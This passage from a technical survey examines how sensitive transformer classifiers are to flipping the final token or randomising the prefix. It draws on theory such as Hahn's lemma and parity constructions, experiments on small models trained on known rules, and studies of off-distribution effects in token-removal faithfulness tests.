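A small hand calculation shows how much this can matter. Code the bits as +1 and −1, let attention weight all positions equally, and let the score be the value at the readout position plus the average over all positions. The classifier answers "yes" if the score is positive. For 99 random bits, the two designs give:

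| Readout position | Shift in score after final-token flip | Flip rate | Prefix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit | 2.02 | 1 | 0 |
| End symbol with value 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

In the first design, the last bit always outweighs the average, so the classifier copies the last bit. The second design computes the majority, so flipping the last bit changes the label only if the other 98 bits split evenly. Both designs use the same bit embeddings and attention rule, but each test gives nearly opposite results on the two designs.

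The second row also shows how a flip rate falls with the input length n. Flipping one bit moves the average by about 2/n, but the average of n random bits is typically about 1/√n away from zero, so the chance that the flip changes the average's sign falls in proportion to 1/√n.

### A tiny shift can still change every label

A classifier's label depends only on which side of a threshold its score falls, so a tiny shift can change the label if all the scores lie close to the threshold. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built two such transformers with hand-chosen weights. Both read the label from a class token at the front, so Hahn's lemma applies to every content token.

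Their first transformer accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. Call that number k, and let n be the length including the class token. The computation takes two layers:

1. Every position attends equally to all positions, which gives it the average k/n.
2. The feed-forward network at position i compares k/n with i/n, which is part of the position vector. It outputs 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, so it marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s.
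3. In the second layer, one attention head leans towards odd positions and another towards even ones. The difference between them is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

For even n the final score is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where the constant c sets how strongly the two heads lean. With c = 1 and n = 100, the score is ±0.00015, and the model accepts with probability 0.50004 or 0.49996. Flipping any bit changes k by one and reverses the sign of the score. The final-token flip would therefore have a change rate of 100 per cent, although the logit difference moves by only 0.0003.

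Chiang and Cholak ran this model on strings of up to 1,000 bits. It classified every string correctly, but its cross-entropy approached 1 bit per string, the same as guessing. Cross-entropy is a loss that penalises low confidence, so Hahn's lemma correctly predicts that the model's confidence fades, but an experimenter who records only labels would miss this.

Layer normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a standard size, can restore the confidence. It divides by the square root of the vector's variance plus a small constant ε. With ε = 0, it can magnify a small difference without limit. The feed-forward assumption in the lemma then fails, and Chiang and Cholak prove that the cross-entropy can be arbitrarily low at every length. Practical implementations use a positive ε. At 10⁻⁵, the value in Chiang and Cholak's training runs, one normalisation step magnifies differences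 by a factor of at most 316, and the lemma applies again for long enough inputs.

### Attention thins out on longer strings

The second transformer accepts strings that start with 1. Its score is half the attention weight on the first bit, with a minus sign if that bit is 0. The weight is e^c/(e^c + n − 1), which is 2.7 per cent for c = 1 and n = 100. This small weight is enough because the other positions contribute exactly zero. Flipping the last bit never changes the label.

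Trained weights are unlikely to produce exact zeros, so Chiang and Cholak examine a one-layer variant in which every bit pushes the score up or down and the first bit gets e^c times the weight of any other. This variant is reliable only if e^c is greater than n − 1. By hand calculation, with e^c = 11 the classifier is right on every ten-bit string but on only about 64 per cent of random 1,000-bit strings, because the other bits often outweigh the first. Flipping the last bit changes the label on about 2.4 per cent of these longer strings, although the rule ignores that bit. The same weights can therefore pass the flip test at one length and fail it at another.

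The remedy is to multiply all attention scores by log n. With c = 1, the first bit then gets n/(2n − 1) of the attention, slightly more than half at any length. The scores now grow with n, so the lemma's limit on a single weight no longer holds.

### One layer can't be sensitive at every position

Hahn's lemma left open whether a single layer could compute parity. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that it can't. Any function that a one-layer transformer computes at all input lengths n has an average sensitivity of at most about √n times a power of log n. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, which grows faster.

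The proof first fixes the last bit, because it is at the readout position and supplies the query. Every other bit then adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator of the attention average and one of two fixed amounts to its denominator. Each attention head therefore outputs a ratio of two linear functions of the bits.

The rest of the network applies a fixed number of simple operations to these ratios. By a theorem from logic, the whole decision then depends only on whether each of a fixed number of polynomials is positive, negative or zero, and the degree of these polynomials doesn't grow with n. A flip can change the label only if it changes at least one of these signs. A 2014 theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of the sign of any fixed-degree polynomial to about √n, again up to logarithmic factors. The sum of a fixed number of such limits grows at the same rate.

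Unlike Hahn's lemma, this result is about labels and needs no limit on the size of the weights or position vectors. It also holds with or without a causal mask, because in a one-layer model only the attention at the readout position matters. The bound is nearly the best possible, because one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n.

Dividing the bound by n gives an upper limit on the probability that flipping a randomly chosen bit changes the label, and this limit falls roughly like 1/√n. The bound doesn't limit the flip rate at any particular position. For example, the rule "last bit is 1" has an average sensitivity of 1 and easily satisfies the bound, even though flipping the last bit always changes the label. The bound also doesn't give a number for forty-bit strings, because the power of log n is unspecified.

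Transformers with more layers can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak needed only two layers, but their position vectors contain i/n, so they depend on the length of the string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction whose position vectors depend only on i. It uses ordinary soft attention and no layer normalisation, and it works with or without a causal mask.

The first layer of this construction splits the string into interleaved pieces, so that each contains few 1s relative to its length. The next two layers encode the number of 1s in each piece in a form that later attention scores can use. In the fourth layer, for each piece, the readout position attends almost entirely to the position whose number equals that count and reads off whether the count is odd or even. The final feed-forward step combines these answers.

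The outputs for the pieces stay close to +1 or −1 at every length, whereas Chiang and Cholak's parity score shrinks towards zero. This doesn't contradict Hahn's lemma, because the position vectors here are unbounded. One entry of the vector at position i is i¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ at position 100.

### Why training seldom finds sensitive functions

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training has to reach them by small steps from a random start. Hahn and Rofin use the loss landscape, meaning how the model's error changes as its weights change, to explain why this is hard for sensitive functions.

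Their first result is a trade-off between large weights and strong magnification by layer normalisation. For each string they multiply together the largest magnification factors of the successive layers and call the product the blow-up. Averaged over uniform strings, it satisfies

C · average(blow-up²) ≥ AS(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

where H is the number of attention heads and C is a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the query and key matrices after the first layer. For parity the right-hand side grows almost like √n, so longer strings require larger weights or a larger blow-up. For majority and for "first bit is 1" it doesn't grow.

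This treatment of "first bit is 1" is more realistic than Hahn's lemma, which predicts that confidence fades for that rule just as for parity, although transformers learn the rule far more easily than parity. The lemma allows for the worst possible string, but Hahn and Rofin show that on nearly all strings, the first layer's attention weights are much less sensitive to flips than in that worst case, even if the query and key matrices are large. A first-layer head can therefore concentrate on one position without increasing C.

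Their second result is that a transformer that is highly sensitive to its input is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. If a model outputs exactly +1 or −1, adding a small random vector to all its weights except the position vectors produces a mean squared change in the output of at least about AS(f)/n, apart from a correction that shrinks exponentially as the hidden states get wider. The random vector can be arbitrarily small, as long as the strings are long enough.

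For parity the ratio is 1, which is the squared error of a model that always outputs 0, so a tiny disturbance removes the signal. For majority the ratio falls towards 0, and the theorem doesn't predict this sensitivity to small disturbances. In transformers that Hahn and Rofin trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the sensitivity rose with length for parity but hardly rose for majority.

Weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore isolated points, and training is unlikely to find one. Chiang and Cholak had noticed this problem in their own construction, where a small error in the one weight that computes k/n ruins the result. The problem largely disappears if the model can write down intermediate results, because it can then compute the parity of the first i bits from bit i and the parity of the first i − 1 bits. Each step is then sensitive to only two inputs.

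Hahn and Rofin prove theorems about the loss landscape, but not about the path training takes through it. The theorems cover transformers without a causal mask, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether causal models face the same limits.

### Noise stability

Average sensitivity comes from changing one position at a time. Haris and colleagues prefer noise stability, which comes from disturbing many positions together. In the standard version for uniform bits, we copy a string x to y, keep each bit with probability ρ and redraw it otherwise. With labels coded as +1 and −1,

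Stab(f) = average of f(x) · f(y)

and the share of pairs with different labels is (1 − Stab(f))/2.

Noise stability can differ between rules with the same average sensitivity, such as "last bit is 1" and "last two bits are both 1". At ρ = 0.5 their noise stabilities are 0.5 and 0.5625, so the noise changes the label on 25 per cent of strings for the first rule and 22 per cent for the second. The gap between simple rules and parity is much wider. On forty bits with ρ = 0.9, the stability is 0.9 for "last bit is 1" and only 0.015 for parity, because parity's stability is multiplied by 0.9 for each bit.

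Haris and colleagues give two reasons for preferring noise stability to average sensitivity. The first is that noise stability extends naturally to real-valued inputs, with Gaussian noise in place of redrawn bits, while average sensitivity doesn't. This matters little for bit-string inputs, where Hahn and Rofin already apply average sensitivity to models with real-valued outputs.

Their second reason is that average sensitivity gives loose predictions about how simple a model is. One measure of a function's simplicity is how little weight the decomposition from the previous section puts on pieces that involve many positions at once. For the much larger model RoBERTa, they derive an upper limit of 0.19 on the weight of pieces with 15 or more positions from average sensitivity, and a limit of 0.02 from noise stability.

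Noise stability treats all positions alike, so we can't tell from a low value whether the last token or the prefix is responsible. Haris and colleagues' theory also leaves out the residual path and averages over all positions at the end, so it can't represent the exemption for a token at the readout position. But in their measurements on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, which do have residual paths, the first and last tokens were consistently the most influential.

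### Applying the limits to a trained classifier

These proofs suggest how flip rates change as strings get longer, but they don't predict the rate for a particular classifier at a particular length. For example, if attention scores range from −5 to 5, the formula behind Hahn's lemma allows a single position to take 99.6 per cent of the attention at n = 100 and still 18 per cent at n = 100,000. Hahn also points out that for any maximum length, some transformer computes parity perfectly up to that length.

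To see the predicted decline, an experimenter has to run the same trained weights at several lengths and record the logit difference as well as the label. If an end symbol follows the content and the scores stay bounded, doubling the length should eventually halve the limit on how far one flip can move the logit difference. Classifiers trained separately for each length don't provide this comparison, because each has its own weights and so its own constant K. A model with learned position vectors provides it only up to the longest position it saw in training.

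A flip rate that stays high at every length is compatible with the lemma if the output is read at the last content token. If the output is read at an end symbol after that token, the output scores are worth checking, because they may lie very close to the threshold, as in Chiang and Cholak's parity model. The high flip rate could also come from attention scores that grow with length or from strong magnification by layer normalisation.

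## Experiments on small transformers trained on known rules

When researchers choose the labelling rule, they know which positions matter before training begins. They can calculate how often a perfect classifier's output would change when they flip the last token or randomise the prefix, then compare those rates with a trained model's. Natural text usually has no known rule from which to calculate such rates.

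If a classifier is highly accurate on uniformly random strings, both its change rates must be close to those of the true rule. Suppose it mislabels a share δ of these strings. Its result on a trial can differ from the rule's only if it mislabels the original string or the altered one. Each of these strings is uniformly random, so both change rates lie within 2δ of the rule's. For a rule with a flip rate of 1, a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy must therefore have a flip rate of at least 98 per cent, apart from sampling error. The tests add more information when accuracy is lower or was measured on a different kind of string, as with the earlier classifier that checks only the last five bits.

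### How a one-layer transformer learns even pairs

In the even-pairs task from the first section, the label is "yes" exactly when the first and last letters match. The definition requires "ab" and "ba" to occur an even number of times in total. Each occurrence is a switch from one letter to the other, so an even number of them leads back to the starting letter.

Huang and colleagues analyse how the one-layer classifier from the same section learns this task. Every letter at every position has its own embedding, so an a and a b in third place have unrelated vectors. The linear layer gives each embedding a token score, and the output is the attention-weighted average of the scores in the string. A positive output means "yes". As before, the last letter supplies the query.

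The training set contains every string up to a maximum length, and each length counts equally. All weights start at zero, and every training step uses the whole set. The attention weights have a higher learning rate during an early stretch of training than later.

The one-letter strings start the first phase. Their first letter is also their last, so the label is always "yes", and training raises the token score of the first position. On the first step the longer strings cancel out, because half are "yes" and half are "no". The model then leans towards "yes" on every string, and its errors on the "no" strings push the scores of all later positions below zero. Meanwhile, the model learns to put more attention on the first letter if it matches the last and less if it doesn't. In "no" strings the attention moves to later positions, especially the second, which occurs in more training strings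 than the third or fourth.

In the second phase, attention hardly changes. The linear layer keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and its direction approaches the one that separates "yes" and "no" strings by the widest margin. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss after t steps falls at least as fast as 1/√t, although their abstract gives the faster rate 1/t.

The experiment used strings of up to six letters, 126 in all. The loss fell quickly towards zero, the first position's score rose, and the scores of the second and third positions fell. The first letter got more attention in "yes" strings than in "no" strings. The first phase lasted 100 steps by design, and the logarithmic growth began after about 600. Two phases also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant.

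A hand-made example shows how the finished model works. The token score is 2 at the first position and −1 at every other position, whichever letters are there. The first letter's attention score is 2 if it matches the last letter and −2 if it doesn't, and all other attention scores are 0.

| String | Weight on first letter | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabba | 0.65 | 0.95 | yes |
| aabb**b** (last letter flipped) | 0.03 | −0.90 | no |
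| **b**abba (first letter flipped) | 0.03 | −0.90 | no |
| a**ba**ba (middle letters changed) | 0.65 | 0.95 | yes |

The last letter changes the label only by deciding how much weight the first letter gets.

The trained model also illustrates the earlier point that a position can receive a large attention weight without influencing the output. In "no" strings of three or more letters, attention concentrates on the second letter because of its low token score, but changing that letter never affects the output.

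### What the tests would return on even pairs

The published plots show the loss, token scores and attention but not change rates, which we can work out from the rule for a perfect classifier. For strings of at least two letters, even pairs is the same as the earlier rule "first bit equals last". A perfect classifier's output therefore changes every time the last bit is flipped, half the time when the prefix is randomised, and never when only the middle letters are redrawn. These rates hold for every base string, so using only a few base strings would not distort the estimates as it did for the rule on the last two bits.

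One-letter strings are an exception. Flipping their only letter leaves the label at "yes", because the first letter changes along with the last.

A classifier that counts switches correctly has the same rates, but its raw score may behave differently. In the solution that Huang and colleagues analyse, changing middle letters leaves the score exactly the same, whereas a counting model could give aaa and aba the same label but different scores. If changing middle letters changes the score, the model isn't using the analysed solution. A constant score doesn't rule out counting, because the last step of a counting model may discard everything except whether the count is odd or even.

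The proof that middle letters have no effect pairs training strings that differ only at one middle position and therefore have the same label. If the model has so far treated a and b alike at that position, the two strings also have the same attention weights and output, so training on them changes the two letters' token scores by the same amount. Both scores start at zero, so they stay equal throughout training. For the first letter, the proof flips the first and last letters together to keep the label the same.

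As printed, the argument applies the single flip to every position from the second onwards, including the last, where a flip reverses the label. The token scores are still equal, because exchanging all a's and b's in a string never changes its label. Random initial weights would break this exact symmetry, so middle letters could change the output slightly in an ordinary training run.

The solution does not generalise to longer strings. If the model has embeddings for seven positions but is trained on strings of at most six letters, all the weights for position 7 stay at zero. On a seven-letter string, attention is then uniform and the output does not depend on the letters, so the flip rate drops from 1 on six-letter strings to 0 on seven-letter strings.

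### The same weights can compute parity

Huang and colleagues also use the trained even-pairs model, without further training, to check whether a string has an even number of b's. In each round, the model compares the first and last letters, and the procedure appends an a if they match or a b if they differ, then deletes the first letter. A string of L letters takes L − 1 rounds, and the last answer gives the parity.

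For abb, the first round compares a with b, which differ. Appending b and deleting the first letter gives bbb. The second round compares b with b, which match, and outputs a, meaning that the number of b's is even.

Redrawing the middle letters has a change rate of 0 for a single run of the model but 1/2 for the whole loop, because every letter takes part in some comparison during the loop. The weights are the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to state whether a change rate describes a single run or the whole loop.

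In a second approach, a model is trained on the individual steps of a parity calculation. When the initial input has four letters, the correct output depends on whether the last letter of the current string matches its first letter at length four, its second at length five and its third at length six. A perfect model has a flip rate of 1 and a prefix rate of 1/2 at all three lengths, so the two tests would not show that the relevant position moves. Randomising one prefix position at a time would show this.

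### Rules that use only a few positions

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers with one to six layers on rules that depend on a few positions of a longer string, and compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one token at a time. The transformers predicted the label from a separate classification token.

One task was to compute the parity of 4 chosen bits out of 40, with 30,000 training strings. The transformers generalised well, while the LSTMs fitted every training string but stayed near 50 per cent accuracy on new ones. When the task was the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs learned the rule easily, but the transformers had difficulty fitting even the training data.

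For the four-bit rule, flipping the final token should change the output every time if the last bit is one of the four, and never otherwise. Randomising the prefix should change the output half the time in both cases, since the prefix contains at least three of the relevant bits. If an experimenter picks the four positions at random, the last bit is among them one time in ten.

The LSTMs that memorised their training data had a much higher average sensitivity than the true rule. Flipping any of the 36 irrelevant bits should never change the label, so any resulting change in the model's prediction is an error. Flipping the final token can therefore reveal memorisation when the last bit is known to be irrelevant. On real text, the same high rate of changed predictions might look like evidence that the last token matters.

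Running the tests on the untrained network would show whether a low rate is a result of training, since a trained transformer that ignores its prefix may have ignored it from the start. Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured the average sensitivity of untrained transformers and LSTMs. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most of the transformers had very low sensitivity, far lower than the LSTMs. With a standard initialisation, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

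Transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings for the four-bit parity when 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels were flipped, although some began to memorise the wrong labels after long training. The amount of training data mattered more than the wrong labels. For this rule, 2,500 training strings could be enough, but every run with 1,000 overfitted. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get the transformers to generalise well when 5 of 100 bits were relevant. The transformers' advantage over LSTMs also disappeared on related tasks with strings of varying length.

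### When noisy inputs favour a simpler rule

Peters and colleagues put the errors in the input instead of the label. They drew a random bit string, computed its label, and then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained the model on the noisy string with the clean string's label to test whether it would learn the true rule and so label clean strings correctly.

The researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs for each setting, with random initial weights and varying widths, depths and learning rates. The transformers had one to six layers, and their median size on one of the tasks was about 32,500 parameters. Some models were trained on 2,000 noisy strings to predict the majority of 5 bits out of 20 or 40, or of 3 out of 50. At modest noise levels, the median transformer did better on these tasks than the best LSTM and came close to the highest accuracy the noise allowed. More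 transformers than LSTMs learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 from noisy strings.

For parity and for majority of an odd number of bits, applying the true rule to the noisy string is also the best way to guess the clean label, but for most rules it isn't. Take the rule "last two bits are both 1" with p = 0.3. Even if both noisy bits are 1, the probability that both clean bits were 1 is only 0.7² = 0.49, so the best guess is always "no". Applying the true rule to the noisy bits is wrong 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for always answering "no". A classifier that learned the better guess would have a change rate of 0 on both tests, although the true rule has a flip rate of 1/2 and a prefix rate of 1/4.

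Peters and colleagues prove that the best guess is usually less sensitive than the true rule. For a randomly chosen rule on many bits, flipping one position changes the true label half the time. By their formula, the same flip changes the best guess about 43 per cent of the time at p = 0.1 and 24 per cent at p = 0.3. They also trained transformers on 3,200 random rules, each of which used 5 to 7 of 10 bits. The models were close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but they learned the true rule only where it nearly matched the best guess.

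This alone does not show that transformers prefer simple rules, because any learner that minimises errors on the noisy data will move towards the best guess. To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues looked for a rule that does almost as well on noisy data as a much simpler alternative. They settled on one that uses 8 of 14 bits and answers "yes" if exactly three or four of the eight are 1, with p = 0.2. A calculation by hand gives "two, three or four 1s" as the best guess:

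| | True rule | Best guess from noisy bits |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on noisy strings | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Errors on clean strings | 0% | 10.9% |
| Flip rate at a relevant position | 43.8% | 32.8% |

The transformers moved towards the simpler solution and failed to learn the true rule. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded high average sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, though only if the term had the right strength. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity contributed to the failure. The simpler rule still has a small advantage on the noisy data, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out the other explanation.

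These two rules' flip rates differ by 11 percentage points, while their accuracies on noisy strings differ by 0.4 points, so a flip test could distinguish them much more easily. The test works only because the experimenter knows the true rule and can calculate its flip rate.

### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different classifiers. Peters and colleagues found this when training models to compute the parity of 4 bits out of 20. The models either learned the rule or failed completely early in training. Suppose half the runs learn a parity rule that includes the last bit and the other half always give the same answer. Flipping the last bit then changes the answer 50 per cent of the time on average, but the rate for each model is either 100 or 0 per cent, so change rates for such a task have to be listed separately for each run.

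The 300 runs per setting differed in width, depth and learning rate as well as in their random start, so the spread in their results doesn't show how much the random start alone contributes. Before adding noise, the researchers removed settings that consistently failed on clean data. At least 70 per cent of the models in the remaining range could learn the clean rule, except on the parity task. A model's failure on noisy data was therefore unlikely to mean that it was too small.

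The even-pairs experiment produces the same model every time it is repeated, because it starts from zero weights and uses every string at every step. This makes the mathematics easier, but the result does not show how often a randomly initialised transformer would find the same solution. Measuring that would require training from many random starts with the same data and architecture, then reporting each model's accuracy and both of its change rates.

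### Replacing chosen tokens

Random replacements are unlikely to hit a rare failure, so researchers sometimes choose the tokens to test for a suspected shortcut. In *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tasks defined in terms of smaller versions of themselves, including adding 1 to a binary number and listing the nodes of a tree in a given order. These models output a sequence instead of a single label. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the procedures the models had learned and found shortcuts that did not follow the recursive definition. They used these findings to explain failures on edge cases that were rare in the training data.

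Adding 1 to a binary number shows why such cases are rare. If the number ends in 0, only the last digit changes, so 10110 becomes 10111. If it ends in a run of 1s, the carry passes through all of them, so 10111 becomes 11000. A model that handles carries through at most five 1s would fail on only 1 in 64 long random numbers, because that is the share ending in six or more 1s.

Random prefixes would rarely contain the pattern that matters, as with the earlier classifier that reversed its answer after ten 1s. An experimenter who suspects the shortcut can put a run of six 1s in the input and compare the output with the correct sum. Changing individual 1s in the run to 0s then shows how far back the model follows the carry. The experimenter needs to record the result digit by digit, since changing one token can alter one part of the output and leave the rest unchanged.

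### Extracting a whole automaton

Automaton extraction aims to recover the complete rule as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one token at a time, changes state at each token, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The extraction algorithm runs the trained classifier on chosen strings and builds an automaton that gives the same labels. It then searches for a string that the two label differently, and uses each such counterexample to choose more strings and improve the automaton.

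The questions resemble prefix randomisation. The algorithm puts two beginnings in the same state if swapping them never changes the label, whatever ending follows, including an empty one. Prefix randomisation tries many beginnings with only one ending, the last token.

For even pairs, the smallest automaton has five states: a start state and one for each combination of first and latest letter. The automaton describes the whole input–output rule and shows what information about the beginning has to be kept. It does not list the influential positions, and comparing outputs can't show how the transformer computes the labels.

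A finite search for counterexamples cannot prove that the automaton and the classifier agree on strings of every length. A classifier trained on short strings may also not follow the same rule at every length, as the seven-letter example for even pairs shows. Extraction then has to stop at a stated maximum length.

### Accuracy on sensitive state-tracking tasks

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) connects sensitivity with accuracy in models much larger than the classifiers discussed so far. It introduces StateBench, a set of artificial problems in which a model reads a series of variable assignments and must work out the variables' final values. The problems have four levels. At the first, a variable keeps its initial value. At the second, assignments can overwrite the value, and at the third they can add to it. The fourth includes swapping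 the values of two variables.

With a single variable, the first three levels give different results on the two tests. If the variable keeps its first value, later assignments have no effect, so only the prefix matters. If each assignment overwrites the one before, only the last assignment matters. If each assignment adds a number, changing any of them changes the total, so both tests show an effect.

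The benchmark defines sensitivity as the number of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. Sensitivity was low at the first two levels and much higher at the last two. Models with 275 million parameters were trained directly on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested on problems with up to 64,000. At the training lengths, the transformers learned the first two levels well but did not fully learn the fourth. On longer problems, they got worse on the first three levels, either immediately or after about ten times the training length, depending on how they encoded position.

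Within the fourth level, problems with higher sensitivity were harder, even for models that had learned the task at the training lengths. Ordering the training problems by increasing sensitivity made almost no difference, apart from a weak improvement for one kind of transformer.

The trend is consistent with the theory that sensitive functions are hard for transformers to learn, but sensitivity may not be the only cause. Overwriting a variable with a constant makes its earlier values irrelevant, so a problem with many overwrites has both low sensitivity and fewer steps that affect the answer. A cleaner comparison would hold the number of relevant steps fixed and vary how often changing one of them changes the answer.

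## Experiments on how the replacement text distorts the result

Neither test gives unfamiliar inputs to a classifier trained on uniformly random bit strings, because flipping the last bit of a uniform string or redrawing its prefix produces another uniform string. On other tasks, the altered string may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data. The predicted label may then change because the input is unusual, even if the model ignores the replaced tokens on ordinary inputs.

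Flipping the last token or randomising the prefix can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose every training input is a balanced string of 40 brackets, where each opening bracket has its own closing bracket later on and none are left over, as in (()()). The label indicates whether the string ends in "()" or "))". Flipping the last bracket always makes the string unbalanced. Keeping the last bracket and redrawing the other 39 at random gives a balanced string about once in 84 draws, or about once in 88 million if there are two kinds of brackets, round and square. If the training data also contained random strings, for instance as examples of invalid input, a string with a random prefix would be less unusual.

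A hypothetical classifier shows what can go wrong. Let s be +1 if the string ends in "()" and −1 if it ends in "))", and let d be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. The classifier's score is s + w·d, and it answers "()" if the score is positive. Every training string has d = 0, so w has no effect on the training loss and can stay at its random starting value. The classifier labels all balanced strings correctly for any w.

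The experimenter keeps the last two brackets and redraws the first 38 at random. If w is 0, the label never changes. If w is 0.6, a hand calculation gives a change rate of 44 per cent for strings ending in "()" and 31 per cent for strings ending in "))". The output does depend on the prefix, but only for unbalanced strings. The change rate reflects a starting weight that training did not change.

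### What each replacement method preserves

Researchers have tried many ways to take tokens out of an input. The table assumes that all inputs have the same length.

| Method | Length and positions | Token frequencies | Correlations between tokens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one token | kept | nearly kept | may break | Does the label change if only this token differs? |
| Uniform redraw of the prefix | kept | lost | lost | How much does the output vary with the prefix over all strings? |
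| Prefix from another real input | kept | kept | kept within the prefix only | Does an ordinary but unrelated prefix change the label? |
| Prefix from a real input with the same last token | kept | kept | kept | How well does the last token predict the label on real inputs? |
| Mask token | kept | lost | lost | What does the model answer when a marker fills the gaps? |
| Deletion | lost | partly kept | partly kept | What does the model answer on the shorter text? |
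| Blocked attention | kept | kept | kept | What does the model answer if no position can read the blocked ones? |

In the bracket task, the first 38 brackets contain two more opening than closing brackets if the string ends in "))", and equal numbers of each if it ends in "()". Replacing them with the prefix of another real input therefore keeps the string balanced if both inputs end in the same two brackets, and unbalances it otherwise.

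Deleting the prefix moves the last token to a new position. In the even-pairs task, it also leaves a one-letter string, whose correct label is always "yes". A perfect classifier would then change its answer on all the "no" strings and none of the "yes" strings. This pattern mostly reflects the rule for one-letter strings.

Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged but makes the computation unusual, because the remaining positions get larger shares of the attention. If the classifier reads its label at the last token and the whole prefix is blocked, that token can attend only to itself.

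Deleting words from natural text also damages the grammar, so *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces them with a redaction marker. A marker doesn't solve every problem. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) notes that removing one concept can change what the rest of the text means.

### Training the model on altered inputs

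*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines a common objection to removing tokens, which is that nobody can tell whether a model does worse because it has lost information or because the input looks strange. Hase et al. reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the change in the prediction.

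Their own objection is that readers expect the result to show what the model learned from its data, but on off-distribution inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and on the designer's choices, as with w in the bracket classifier. For example, suppose BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, is further trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing each word with the mask token makes every altered input the same lone mask. The sentiment data contain no such input, yet the model's output for it affects every importance score.

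To compare replacement methods, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the SNLI and SST-2 datasets, with ten random seeds each. In SNLI, the models classify how two sentences are logically related, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. Both models are far larger than the classifiers discussed here. The researchers removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random, the same tokens for every method, and used the drop in accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was.

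The two best methods were blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token. Setting the removed tokens' embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than using the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Deleting the tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on the same data. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

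That last result shows a weakness in using accuracy to measure how unfamiliar a text is. A plausible replacement can be evidence for the wrong label. If "dull" becomes "charming", the review is still fluent but now sounds positive, so accuracy may fall even though the text is ordinary.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including altered inputs in training. For each training example, they added a copy that kept the original label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement methods. It lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

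The training also changed which tokens seemed to be enough for a prediction. On SNLI, a random search looked for small sets of tokens that would preserve the model's confidence by themselves. Compared with the full text, the best sets raised confidence by 1.5 points on average in ordinary models but lowered it by 15.4 points in models trained on altered inputs. So a few kept tokens can look sufficient partly because the model responds oddly to the gaps around them. However, the two groups of models were trained differently, so they may also have learned to rely on different words.

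In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) tested a similar remedy on RoBERTa, using 16 classification datasets. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Masking every token leaves only the length of the text, so a model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Only the models given the masked training reached that accuracy, and their accuracy on unmasked text did not fall.

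Madsen and colleagues also compared the hidden states on masked test inputs with those on masked validation data. Models given the masked training were the only ones for which a statistical test consistently found no sign that the test inputs were unfamiliar. This result doesn't prove that the inputs were familiar. Probably because the validation data contained few fully masked examples, the test also flagged some fully masked text on which the model's accuracy was normal.

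This is good evidence that masked training works, but experimenters have to train the model this way before the test. Applying masked training to an existing classifier produces a different model, which may use different input positions.

The remedy also suits mask tokens better than random redraws. A mask shows the model which tokens are missing, so the model can learn to be less certain. A redrawn bit looks like any other bit, so keeping the old label on the altered string adds errors to the training data. The experiments with noisy inputs in the previous section showed that such errors can lead a transformer to learn a simpler rule than the true one.

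### Generated replacements

A language model can also write fluent replacements. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) did this for autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token instead of filling in masked ones.

The researchers tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one general instruction-following model. An importance method ranked the input tokens by their apparent effect on the prediction. The researchers masked the top 10 per cent, and a second model, the editor, filled the gaps with text meant to produce the model's second-choice label. If the label stayed the same, they masked another 10 per cent, up to half the text. They rated an importance method higher when the editor needed to change fewer tokens.

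They used probability under Gemma to check whether altered text was unfamiliar. They counted a text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99 per cent of 200 original texts. The table gives the share of altered film reviews that were off-distribution, as a range over three importance methods.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Three editor models | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
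| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
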